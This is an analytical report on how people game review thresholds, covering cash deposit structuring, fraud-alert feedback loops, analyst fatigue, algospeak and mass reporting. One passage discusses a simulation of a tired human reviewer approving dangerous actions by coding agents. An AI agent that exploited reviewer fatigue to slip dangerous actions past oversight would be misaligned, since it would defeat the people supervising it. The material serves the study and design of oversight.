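In the earlier example, cases with a risk score of 70 or more go to a reviewer. Suppose that avoiding review is worth $450 to each subject, and that disguising a case to lower its score by *d* points costs $4 × *d*². A subject at 70 pays $4 to reach 69, and one at 79 pays $400. A subject at 80 would have to pay $484, which is more than avoiding review is worth, and so keeps the same score. Everyone from 70 to 79 therefore moves to 69, and nobody goes lower because 69 is enough to avoid review.

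If 20 subjects started at each score, the distribution changes like this:

| Score | Subjects before | Subjects after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 68 | 180 | 180 |
| 69 | 20 | 220 |
| 70 to 79 | 200 | 0 |
| 80 to 89 | 200 | 200 |

Scores now pile up just below the threshold, leaving a gap just above it. The gap is ten points wide because that is the farthest a subject can profitably move, so an operator can infer from its width how much evasion is worth relative to its cost. If the gain doubled to $900, the gap would widen only to 14 points, because the cost of moving rises with the square of the distance.

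Real data would look less tidy. Some subjects don't know the threshold, others wouldn't cheat, and cheating is harder for some than for others, so an analyst would more likely see a dip and a bump. A bump is still useful for monitoring a rule, but it doesn't identify the people who moved. In the table, 20 of the 220 subjects at 69 belong there. With cash, the honest share may be much larger, because plenty of businesses take in around $9,500. FinCEN has told banks that a deposit near $10,000 does not by itself oblige them to file a suspicious activity report. They need some reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the cash report.

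Making structuring an offence adds an expected loss that applies however short the move is. If the risk of being caught costs a subject in the example $200 on average, the gain falls from $450 to $250 and the reach from ten points to seven. An expected loss of $450 would stop everyone. The rule that banks must add up a day's deposits raises the other term, the difficulty of the move, by making a deposit harder to split successfully.

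An operator can also move the threshold. If it quietly starts reviewing cases at 60, it catches all 220 subjects at 69, but only until subjects learn of the change. If it instead announces the new threshold, a subject whose true score is 70 would have to pay $484 to get down to 59, and so gives up. Subjects with true scores from 60 to 69 can afford to move to 59, and they do. The operator then reviews exactly the people it originally wanted to review, those with true scores of 70 and above.

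So in this simple model, the operator can cancel out the gaming by lowering the threshold by the subjects' reach, but people still spend money on disguises. With the threshold at 70, the people the operator wanted to review spent a total of $30,800 to get their scores down to 69. With the threshold at 60, people the operator doesn't want to review spend the same amount to get down to 59, and any of them who refuse to disguise their scores are reviewed unnecessarily. The correction also depends on everyone having the same reach. If some people can lower their scores by 20 points, no single shift of the threshold is right for everyone.

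### A middle band for doubtful cases

Chow's rule sets two thresholds and sends the doubtful cases between them to a person. Alkarmi and colleagues work out how this band affects people who can disguise themselves. In their model, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and a high score is good for the subject. Only people above zero are truly qualified. The operator accepts scores of *T* or more, refuses those of −*T* or less and passes on the rest. Its loss is 1 for each mistake and *c* for each case it passes on.

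A subject gains 1 if it is accepted. As before, what it loses by disguising itself rises with the square of the distance it moves. *K* is the furthest it can move without losing more than it gains.

If *K* is 1 and there is no band, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to 0 and gets accepted. The software wrongly accepts all of them, a quarter of all subjects, so the operator loses 0.25 per case on average. If the band runs from −1 to 1, an unqualified subject would have to climb more than one point to reach 1 and be accepted. That costs more than acceptance is worth, so none of them tries. If sending a case to review costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, as with the earlier $5 review and $100 error, the operator's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0125.

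This burdens other people. A quarter of all subjects now go to review. Another quarter, all of them qualified, have to make themselves look even better than they are to avoid review, and they spend on average a third of what acceptance is worth.

Whether the band deters anyone depends on how easy disguise is, which increases with *K*, and on how much the operator loses by passing on a case. When *K* is at most 2 and the loss from passing on a case is less than half the loss from a mistake, the best band stops all manipulation by unqualified subjects. If the loss from passing is larger than that, the operator does better with a narrower band, and total disguise among the unqualified falls by only a quarter. The band can backfire as disguise gets easier. When the loss from passing is small, total disguise exceeds what it would have been without a band once *K* reaches about 2.8, because those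 who still disguise themselves have to raise their scores further. Once *K* is above 4, everybody can reach any score. The operator then loses just as much with a band as without one, and the band can increase disguise but not reduce it.

Alkarmi and colleagues also ran simulations in which a score didn't show with certainty who was qualified. The band again had little effect when disguise was very easy or too difficult to be worthwhile, and the most effect in between. They prove that having the option of a band can't hurt an operator that uses it optimally, a modest result because the operator can always set the band's width to zero. More usefully, they show that an operator expecting manipulation should send at least as many cases to reviewers as one facing honest subjects.

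For anyone running a review team, the main weakness of these results is that they leave out the reviewer. They assume that a subject in the band gets nothing, but real reviewers accept people, some of them wrongly. The band deters well only if the people it is meant to deter don't find a review attractive. Suppose reviewers accept every qualified subject and one in four of the unqualified. At *K* = 1, subjects scoring as low as −1.5, whom the software would have refused, would then move into the band for a one-in-four chance of acceptance. Qualified subjects in the band would also stop disguising themselves and wait for the reviewer. If the operator kept the same band, the queue would grow from 25% of all subjects to more than 60%.

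### Several tests in a row

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models subjects who can either improve, which can have lasting effects, or disguise themselves, which they must do again for each new test. Subjects move through a series of levels, each with a harder test and a larger reward. At each level a classifier promotes them, demotes them or declines to decide, which leaves them where they are and does not bring in a human. The classifier declines most often when its prediction is least certain. It always declines when it estimates a 50% chance that the subject is qualified, and it declines 36% of the time when it estimates a 90% chance.

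A subject can game the test or actually improve. Gaming takes less effort per point, the classifier can't distinguish the two, and improvement wears off at a constant rate. A subject facing a single test would therefore always game it, but one facing a series of tests may choose to improve instead.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a subject is ten points short of passing, and each point costs $3 to gain by gaming or $5 by improving. A tenth of any improvement wears off before the next test. Gaming costs $30 for every test, while improvement costs $50 for the first test and $5 for each later one, so improvement is cheaper after two tests, at $55 against $60. But if three-quarters of the improvement wore off each time, keeping it up would cost $37.50 a test, and gaming would always be cheaper.

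Huang and colleagues find that when thresholds rise in small steps, people who never game can do better in the long run than people who never improve. Other sequences of thresholds have the opposite effect and let completely unqualified people reach very high levels. Huang and colleagues assume that people know all the rules and choose what is best for the current test, without planning ahead.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, find that a single test can lead some people to improve. The apparent contradiction comes from their different assumption that improvement can raise a score further than manipulation is likely to. A person well below the threshold may therefore find that only improvement, the harder option, has a good chance of working. An operator that expects this response sets a stricter threshold, and more people then choose to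 improve.

These results apply better to exams and credit than to cash deposits. A borrower can become more creditworthy, but a launderer can't change where the money came from, and can only stop or find another route. For crime, the useful part of the sequence model is probably that each additional independent check takes more effort to game, because it requires another disguise.

### Whether to keep the threshold secret

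The obvious response is to hide the threshold. If subjects don't know where it is, some will disguise themselves too little and others more than they need to.

Suppose the single threshold is again at 70, but subjects believe that 60 and 70 are equally likely. As far as a subject knows, moving from 75 to 69 now has only a 50% chance of working, so it is worth $225 instead of $450. The reach falls from ten points to seven, and 140 of the people who ought to be reviewed evade it instead of 200. This secrecy helps the operator, but it also affects the 140 people with true scores from 60 to 66. They were never going to be reviewed, yet they now find it worth paying to get down to 59 in case the threshold is 60.

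The gain may also fade as people share what they learn. Shao and colleagues group Ghalme and colleagues (2021) with research on hidden rules in which subjects imitate or learn from one another. This presumably helps organised offenders most, since a group with fifty accounts can try different amounts and see which ones draw questions, while a shopkeeper with one account can learn much less this way.

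Shao and colleagues argue that hiding a rule can leave the operator worse off. In their model, subjects arrive one at a time and the operator revises its rule as it learns. Subjects can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students do when they look up last year's admission cut-offs. The operator's worst-case number of mistakes can then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight subjects give to older rules. If γ is 0.9, the factor is ten. In other situations, the factor is the number of different true profiles that subjects can disguise as the same profile.

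The second factor arises because the operator learns less from its mistakes when subjects have to guess the rule. A subject who knows the rule and can't get around it has no reason to hide its true features, but one who is guessing may adopt a disguise that doesn't work. If fifty kinds of subject could have ended up looking like this one, the operator can't tell which kind it has misjudged.

How far this applies to escalation is uncertain. The results concern the worst case, so they don't establish that secrecy backfires on average. They also count mistakes made while the operator is still looking for a good rule. An operator that started with the right rule and never changed it would make no mistakes in this model, whether or not it published the rule. Shao and colleagues also assume that the operator learns the truth about every case after deciding it. Under selective labels, a real operator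 learns the truth about only some cases, so it may have even more trouble working out how people respond to a hidden rule.

A rule can also change how hard it is to game later. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh give the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their experiments, some of them built on real admissions data, an operator that planned for such effects accepted worse results in the first round but had lower losses overall, partly because its first rule made later gaming harder. This is a reason not to keep any rule, public or secret, for fifty years, since people have time to get good at evading it.

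An operator has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Shao and colleagues list earlier proposals to release several candidate rules with the real one among them, or to add randomness to the decisions. Suppose the operator in the example publishes its threshold of 70 and also reviews a random fifth of the cases below it. Getting to 69 is now worth $360, so the reach falls by only one point and 20 of the 200 evaders give up. The other 180 still move, but reviewers then see about 36 of them. Random checks at this rate catch more evaders than they deter, and they also supply labels from below the threshold. The operator also has to pay for reviewing a fifth of the harmless cases there.

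Publishing a threshold also helps people who aren't trying to evade it. Someone whose payments keep getting held up can't challenge a rule without knowing what it is. Outside auditors need to know the threshold too. GAO could judge the cash limit because it knew the limit and could obtain the reports. But an operator can show a threshold to an examiner without telling its customers. For example, the OCC had a claim to know U.S. Bank's alert limits even though the bank's customers had no particular claim to know them.

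The government could not realistically have kept the cash limit secret, because every bank in the country has to apply it. But publishing the limit can harm honest customers. Someone who knows about the $10,000 limit but not the law against structuring may split a deposit just to avoid paperwork, and so commit an offence that someone unaware of the limit would not.

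## Card-fraud alerts: a model that learns only from the cases it sends to analysts

The threshold for reviewing a card payment can change every day, unlike the $10,000 cash limit, which has stayed the same since 1972. A card company's analysts can check only a fixed number of the highest-scoring cards, so the threshold moves with the day's payments, much as it did at U.S. Bank. The analysts' findings are then used to train the model that produces the scores, so the threshold affects which frauds the model learns to recognise, even if no fraudster discovers it.

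In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system of this kind, based on the one their industrial partner used. Their data come from 2013 to 2015, so the account is historical, but researchers are still working on the problems it describes.

### A day of alerts

When someone pays by card, the terminal first checks details such as the PIN, the balance and whether the card is blocked. Blocking rules, which analysts write by hand, then reject any clearly fraudulent payment. Every payment that passes these rules goes through.

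The system looks for less obvious fraud only after it has authorised the payment. It adds facts about the cardholder, such as average spending and the place of the last purchase, and then scores the payment. Some scores come from additional handwritten rules. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues couldn't disclose the real ones, but their example rule gives a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. Other scores come from a model trained on past payments to estimate the probability of fraud.

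Analysts take the riskiest cases and phone the cardholders. When they confirm a fraud, they block the card and check its other recent payments. The review comes too late to stop the payment that caused the alert, but it can stop later ones.

These checks give the operator its only recent labels, the records of whether a payment was fraudulent or genuine. All the other labels depend on cardholders reading their statements and disputing charges. If nobody has complained after a set period, such as a month, the system labels the payment genuine and trains the model on it. Almost all of these default labels are right, because fraud is rare. But a fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed also enters the training data as a genuine payment.

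Sources differ on how long labels take to arrive. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) puts the delay in fraud detection at weeks to months, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 30 to 180 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work on card fraud in which operators could assume labels were known after several days. These figures probably measure different things. An operator can decide after a week to treat an undisputed payment as genuine, but a dispute may still arrive months later.

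### One hundred cards a day

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several ways of training the model on more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The larger of their two datasets covers August 2014 to May 2015 and has about 185,000 purchases a day. They agreed with their industrial partner to assume that analysts could check 100 cards a day. No analysts took part in the experiment, so each model received the recorded labels for payments on the cards in its top 100. In the main tests, the labels for all other payments arrived a week later.

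A model trained on all the labels together learns little from the analysts' few, because more than a million older labels outnumber them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the last 15 days of analysts' labels and another on eight days of delayed labels, then averaged the two probabilities. The table gives their results for 2014–15. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment.

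| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in two averaged models | 37 | 0.94 |
| All recent labels, with no delay | 30 | 0.96 |

The last row is an ideal, because no operator can know immediately whether every payment is fraudulent. The two averaged models had the best yield, at 37%. The model trained only on analysts' labels found slightly more fraud in its top 100 than the model with complete and current labels, but it was the worst of the five at ranking payments overall. It ranked a genuine payment above a fraudulent one about 13% of the time, against 4% for the model with complete labels. Training on alerts had made it good at ranking the kind of payment that becomes an alert but poor at ranking the rest.

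Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that yield is probably the most meaningful measure of a fraud model, because analysts can check only a few alerts and may start to ignore them if too many are false. That is a good reason to track yield, but an operator that looked only at yield would choose the model trained on analysts' labels over the one trained on complete labels, and would never see how badly the chosen model ranked the transactions outside its alerts.

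Yield also depends on how much fraud there is. All the models did best in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and had low yields in October 2014, the month with the fewest. Yield can rise even when analysts miss more fraud. Suppose they check 100 cards a day. If 50 cards are fraudulent one day and they find 30, the yield is 30% and they miss 20. If 150 are fraudulent another day and they find 60, the yield is 60% but they miss 90.

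To allow for this, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also divide the number of fraudulent cards found by the maximum possible with the same number of checks. On the 2013 data, with labels delayed by 15 days, the two averaged models reached 40% of that maximum with 100 checks a day and 48% with 300. The researchers suggest that companies use these figures to decide whether more analysts would be worth the cost. The figures are a rough guide, because the measure is the share of checks that find fraud when fraudulent cards outnumber checks, but the share of fraudulent cards caught when checks outnumber them.

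### How missed fraud stays missed

The feedback loop begins when the model scores some kind of fraud too low to reach the top 100. Analysts don't phone the affected cardholders, so they never label the payments as fraud. The operator retrains the model at the end of the day on the labels it has, and the next day the same kind of fraud scores low again.

If the model instead scores harmless payments too high, analysts check them and label them genuine, and retraining lowers the scores. The errors that last are therefore mostly scores that are too low.

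Suppose 1,000 cards a day show large purchases of electronics and another 1,000 show small subscription charges. Fraud accounts for 30% of the electronics cases and 40% of the subscription cases, but the model starts with an estimate of 2% for subscriptions. All 100 checks therefore go to electronics and find about 30 frauds, as the model predicted, although 100 checks on subscriptions would have found about 40. The model looks well calibrated on the cases analysts checked, and its estimate for subscriptions stays at 2% because they checked none of those.

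Complaints can break this loop, but not always. Suppose every victim of the electronics fraud complains, but only half the victims of the subscription fraud notice the charge. After a month, 20% of the subscription cases are labelled as fraud. That is ten times the model's first estimate but still below the 30% for electronics, so the analysts keep checking only electronics. The unnoticed half of the subscription frauds enter the training data as genuine payments.

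The test data in the experiment have the same weakness. If a model had flagged a fraud that nobody reported, it would have counted as a false alarm, because the payment was recorded as genuine. So the results can't show which model is best at finding fraud that customers overlook.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried *importance weighting*, a standard correction for unrepresentative data. It weights each training case by the overall chance of selection divided by that case's own chance. If analysts check one payment in ten overall, a payment they had a 50% chance of checking counts as a fifth of a case, and one they had a 1% chance of checking counts as ten cases. With this correction, the yield of the model trained on analysts' labels fell from 32% to 26%, although the weighted version also used a slightly different type of model.

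They say the correction failed because analysts are most likely to check the payments that are most likely to be fraudulent, so it gives the clearest frauds the least weight. The correction worked when they chose the training payments at random from those above €500, because selection then depended on the amount and not on how suspicious the payment looked. No weighting can help with a kind of payment that analysts never check, because there are no examples to weight.

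Insurers have the same problem when they always investigate the claims with the highest scores. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can keep a model from learning the true pattern of fraud, and proposes giving even low-scoring claims a small chance of investigation. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had ruled out using analysts' time to gather informative labels, because each check would leave a riskier payment unchecked. They were right about the trade-off on any given day, but their argument leaves out what the model would learn from those labels for later days.

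### The feedback loop, new tactics and the time of year

A fraud model can also get worse because fraudsters have changed their methods or because customers shop differently in December. A new fraud method requires fresher labels, the feedback loop requires labels for transactions that didn't trigger alerts, and a seasonal change may require only training data from last December.

One way to measure drift is to give two models equally complete labels of different ages and compare them on the same payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did this with a 15-day delay on the 2014–15 data. The model with complete and current labels had a yield of 31%. A model that they retrained every day on labels at least 15 days old had a yield of 24%, and one that they never retrained had 23%. (One sentence in the paper has the last two the wrong way round, but the figures are clear.)

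Most of the loss came from a delay of just 15 days. Fraud may change that fast, but thieves often use a stolen card several times, so a fresh label may only help the model recognise the same card a few days later. In a real system, the analyst would already have blocked that card. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card numbers for this reason, but they kept the features that describe each card's recent spending, so the experiment may still overstate the value of fresh labels.

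To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, an operator would hold the age of the labels constant and change which payments have them. Comparing the model trained on analysts' labels (AUC 0.87) with the one trained on complete labels (AUC 0.96) comes close to this test, but the first model also had far fewer payments to learn from. A fairer comparison would train the second model on a random sample of payments the same size as the first model's training set.

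An operator can make these comparisons only after the labels arrive. Until then, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* explains, the operator can detect only changes in the payments themselves, and the detectors for this are prone to false alarms. Christmas shopping could set one off even if fraud hadn't changed. The detectors would also probably miss a fraudster who copied an ordinary customer's habits.

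*Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measured how card payments change over time and found strongly periodic patterns. Because seasonal changes repeat, an operator can compare this December with last December instead of with November.

New fraud tactics are less likely to be seasonal and may appear after defences change. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) notes that when an online merchant adopts a new strategy, fraudsters may quickly find another weakness or look elsewhere. If disputes over low-scoring payments suddenly increase after a new blocking rule, fraudsters have probably adapted. If customers dispute the same kind of low-scoring payment month after month, and retraining doesn't raise its score, the feedback loop is the more likely cause.

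Analysts' labels help with drift even though they also create the loop. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from non-adjacent months to produce ten sudden changes. The yield of the model trained on delayed labels fell by 12.5%, while the yield from averaging the two models fell by 7.7%. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses a similar pair of models and also calls analysts' feedback very important for dealing with drift. But this feedback can help with a new type of fraud only if some cases of it score high enough for an analyst to see.

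Newer methods are designed to estimate a model's decline before the labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes PRODEM, a 2025 method that its developers tested on Mastercard data. PRODEM shows that such estimates are feasible, but outside researchers can't get the data, and monthly results are too coarse for operators' daily or weekly decisions. The main open-source alternative estimates performance from the model's own confidence, so it is unlikely to reveal a fraud that the model confidently scores as genuine.

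### How much analysts can handle

The experiments so far assume that analysts provide a fixed number of identical, reliable checks. Real analysts have different strengths, and they get tired.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a learning-to-defer method that accounts for differences between analysts and limits on how many cases each can take. One model estimates the probability that an alert is fraud. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that alert correctly, and it can learn this even if only one analyst reviewed each past case. A solver then assigns the whole batch of alerts at once to minimize the expected cost of errors within each analyst's limit.

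Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best analyst for one case may be needed more for another. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the first case and a 90% chance for the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If the system gives the first case to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving Ben the first case and Ana the second raises it to 1.80.

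Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, not card payments, with teams of nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the main rival method in five of six combinations of alert volume and error costs, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random.

The simulated analysts are as reliable on their hundredth case as on their first. DeCCaF also assigns only alerts that another model has already raised, so it can't help with fraud that scored too low to become an alert.

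Alves and colleagues point out two practical dangers. First, some methods train a model to do well only on the cases it will keep. If several analysts are then away, the model has to decide cases it was never trained to handle. Second, a system may send the hardest cases to the best analysts, which raises their error rates. A manager who ranks staff by accuracy could then penalise the most skilled analysts. Occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases would allow a fair comparison.

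Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop the assumption that accuracy stays constant. In their method, FALCON, a simulated reviewer warms up, peaks and then tires. One of their example curves starts at 90% accuracy and peaks at 100%. For a session of 200 cases, the peak comes after ten reviews, and from then on the curve is:

accuracy after *n* reviews = 0.70 + 0.30 ÷ (1 + e^(0.1 × (*n* − 75)))

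The reviewer's accuracy falls to 85% after 75 reviews and about 72% after 100. A system with a fixed threshold would send this reviewer two equally difficult cases even if one came at the start of the session and the other at the end. FALCON counts the reviews so far and may leave the later case to the software. It learns when to do this by trial and error in simulation, with penalties for sending the reviewer more or fewer cases than the budget sets.

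Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, including tissue slides and photographs that people had labelled by emotion. FALCON was generally more accurate whatever share of cases the software kept. None of the data concerned fraud, and the reviewers were simulated, using fatigue curves based on psychology research. A simulated reviewer was no more likely to get a hard case wrong than an easy one. Zhang and colleagues cite a real radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but one case isn't enough for an operator to work out how steep the curve should be.

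Fatigue also affects how many cases a system should escalate in the first place. Turan repeated the simulation of a reviewer for coding agents with three levels of capacity, meaning the number of reviews before reliability starts to fall:

| Reviewer capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
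| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation at all three levels, but this follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts, but most of the requests may have been harmless, so this doesn't show how many users had stopped paying attention.

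The rates of 64% and 72% also depend on the mix of actions in the test. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions, about two-thirds, as dangerous. Only about 0.2% of card payments are fraudulent, so an operator that escalated 64% of all payments would overwhelm its analysts with genuine purchases.

An operator need not stop escalating as soon as reviewers begin to tire, because even a very tired reviewer in Turan's simulation catches one dangerous action in five, while automatic approval catches none. At an escalation rate of 64%, the simulated reviewer sees 80 actions, far more than the 10 or 25 after which reliability starts to fall.

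Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because an operator can eventually measure whether people or software judge better. But analysts still get tired even if someone can check their work later. Late labels make it possible to measure the curve that Turan had to assume. A card company could group the payments that analysts marked as genuine by hour of the shift, then count those that cardholders later disputed. It would have to assign cases in random order, because analysts who start with the highest-scoring cases see the most fraud while they are still fresh.

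## Social media users who avoid or trigger human review

Some social media users disguise their own posts to keep them away from moderators, and some report other people's posts in the hope that the platform will take them down. With card payments, fraudsters want to avoid human review, but hardly anybody has a reason to trigger it.

A platform usually sends a post to a moderator because a classifier gave it a high score, other users reported it, or many people have seen it.

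### Algospeak

Platforms rely on scores mainly because they have so many posts to check, and because a classifier can check a post before anyone sees it. But the score depends largely on the post's wording, which the author controls.

*Algospeak* is wording that users have changed so that people will understand a post but moderation software won't. It includes odd spellings, substitute words and emoji. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) contrasts it with a secret code, which keeps other people out. People who use algospeak want to reach a wide audience.

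This limits how heavy the disguise can be. Fillies and colleagues altered 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in different ways and to different degrees, and tested the resulting 700 versions on seven language models. The more wording they altered, the worse the models generally became at detecting the misinformation, but also at working out the original words. This suggests that authors who disguise their posts more heavily also lose readers. But the models stood in for human readers, so the experiment doesn't show how much alteration would stop real people from understanding.

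Many people who use algospeak aren't spreading anything harmful. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who turned to algospeak because they considered TikTok's moderation excessive and were losing income when the platform suppressed their videos. They acted on their own guesses about how the system works, which researchers call folk theories.

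Posts that break no rule can also lose their audience. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) explains that video recommendation software may learn to hold back posts by LGBTQ+ creators because the posts resemble earlier ones that drew hostile reactions.

These studies are good evidence of why people disguise their words, but they don't show how often TikTok wrongly removed or suppressed a post. A creator whose views fall can't easily tell whether TikTok suppressed the video or viewers found it dull. As with any hidden threshold, creators who have to guess will probably also disguise words that wouldn't have caused trouble.

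York and McSherry (2026) note in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that they called in 2020 for automated moderation to be highly transparent. Publishing the list of words that raise a score would save lawful users from having to guess them, but, as disclosure usually does, it would also help people who want to evade review.

### How well language models recognise coded wording

Users can replace a code word once moderators recognise it, so a fixed list of words goes out of date. A large language model might do better, because it can infer an unfamiliar word's meaning from the rest of the post.

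Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested this on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a smaller social network. Two people read every post and found coded wording in 44.8% of them, so a model that always answered "not coded" would have been right about 55% of the time. The researchers deliberately included posts with suspected code words, so the 44.8% figure doesn't show how common coded wording is among all posts.

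Each model got the same four examples and judged the posts twice, first without further help and then with a description of 11 ways to disguise a meaning. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is without the description and the second is with it. The last two columns are approximations derived from the accuracy and average recall that Firoozfar and colleagues report. Recall is the share of coded posts, or of plain posts, that the model gets right.

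| Model | Accuracy | Coded posts found | Plain posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5%, 84.3% | 60%, 77% | 7%, 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2%, 83.2% | 72%, 80% | 9%, 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8%, 82.8% | 67%, 73% | 10%, 9% |

With the description, all three models found more of the coded posts, which made the rule harder to avoid. But GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also flagged more plain posts, so users were more likely to trigger the rule by accident.

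False alarms would matter more on a real platform, where coded posts are presumably much rarer than in the test. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 contain coded wording. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 without the description would flag 60 of them, along with about 700 plain posts. With the description, it would flag 77, along with about 1,000 plain posts. Moderators would review roughly 300 more plain posts to see 17 more coded ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because many of the plain posts in the test contained suspicious words and were harder to judge than ordinary posts.

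A worse description of the disguises can make models less accurate than no description at all. This happened to all three models when Firoozfar and colleagues used the categories from two earlier studies, possibly because the models looked only for the disguises on the list. Simpler classifiers, trained on some code words and tested on others, reached only about 68%.

The test also measured whether a post was coded, but coded posts don't necessarily break a rule. A nurse writing about suicide prevention and someone encouraging suicide could use the same substitute word. Sending every coded post to a moderator would single out creators who had started using algospeak because of earlier moderation mistakes. It would make more sense for the model to work out what the word means and then score the post as if it were written plainly.

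*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found a similar trade-off in Chinese online reviews, with no model best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of the coded reviews but raised more false alarms. The flags from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, were the most likely to be right.

Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports on a survey of this research by Google staff. They found that models still struggle with sarcasm and coded hate speech, and that models trained to be cautious tend to flag harmless posts that touch on sensitive subjects. Large models are also too expensive to run on every post, so platforms use small models for easy cases and large ones for ambiguous cases. This adds another escalation threshold before the one for human review. If the small model classifies a coded post as harmless, the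 post never reaches the large model that could have decoded it, so test results for large models may overstate how much a platform would catch.

The newer models let a platform respond faster. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, explains that older classifiers needed weeks or months of relabelling and retraining when a policy changed, whereas an operator can now edit a written policy that the model reads. He describes taking about an hour to make a classifier that detects requests, including coded ones, to undress real people in photographs. He says he hadn't tried it on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there. Willner also co-founded a company that develops such classifiers. A quick edit can also cover lawful posts that the old policy didn't, so the operator needs to test edits about as quickly as it makes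 them.

### False reports

User reports, which platforms get for free, can catch some posts that software misses, because the people who see a post may know the slang or the person it's aimed at. In interviews for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), some people who report posts supposed that platforms depend on users because no team could monitor everything. Another suspected that platforms ignore reports about posts that bring in traffic. These are guesses about the companies' motives, but users who think reporting is pointless will presumably report less.

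In *mass reporting*, a group coordinates reports against a person or post, whether or not the post breaks a rule. Meta announced in April 2022 that it had removed about 200 accounts in Russia whose owners had worked together to file false reports, mostly against people in Ukraine and Russia. With enough reports, such a group can get a post reviewed without fooling the classifier, or get it removed if the platform lets software act on reports alone.

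Raising the number of reports that triggers a review makes it harder for a group to send harmless posts to moderators, but it also delays the review of harmful ones. Suppose a video goes to a moderator after ten reports, and one viewer in 1,000 reports a harmful video. A harmful video then gets about 10,000 views before a moderator sees it, while ten people working together can send a harmless one to review almost immediately. If the platform requires 100 reports instead, the group needs 100 accounts, but the harmful video gets about 100,000 views before review. If most of its viewers approve of it and only one in 20,000 reports it, it gets about two million.

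A platform could instead discount reports that arrive in a sudden burst, but it would then also discount sincere reports from a thousand unconnected viewers who were all frightened by the same video within an hour.

False reports may be uncommon overall. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, a site where users answered each other's questions and human inspectors checked reports of abuse. Users with more reports against them also had more reports that inspectors upheld, and the researchers concluded that people were generally not abusing the reporting system. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation would be just as high if inspectors had rejected half the reports against every user. Even if false reports are rare overall, a campaign of them could still harm the user it targets.

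In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 survey respondents stressed the need to prevent abuse of reporting, for instance by checking that a report comes from a human and isn't part of a political agenda. They also wanted platforms to hide the identity of people who report, to protect them from retaliation. Anonymity, though, makes it harder for the target or an outside researcher to show that the reports against a post came from one group. Yahoo Answers didn't penalize false reports, perhaps because penalties might have put off honest users.

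False reports take up moderators' time even when they are rejected. According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Complaint Against TikTok Inc* (2024), which cites press reports, TikTok expected moderators to review up to 1,000 videos a day. Over eight hours, that is about 29 seconds per video, though the state puts the figure below 20. A campaign that reported 1,000 harmless videos could therefore use up a moderator's whole day. The state also alleges that TikTok told moderators to leave a video up if in doubt. That would protect the targets of false reports but also leave up some harmful videos that users had reported in good faith.

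### Review that starts after a number of views

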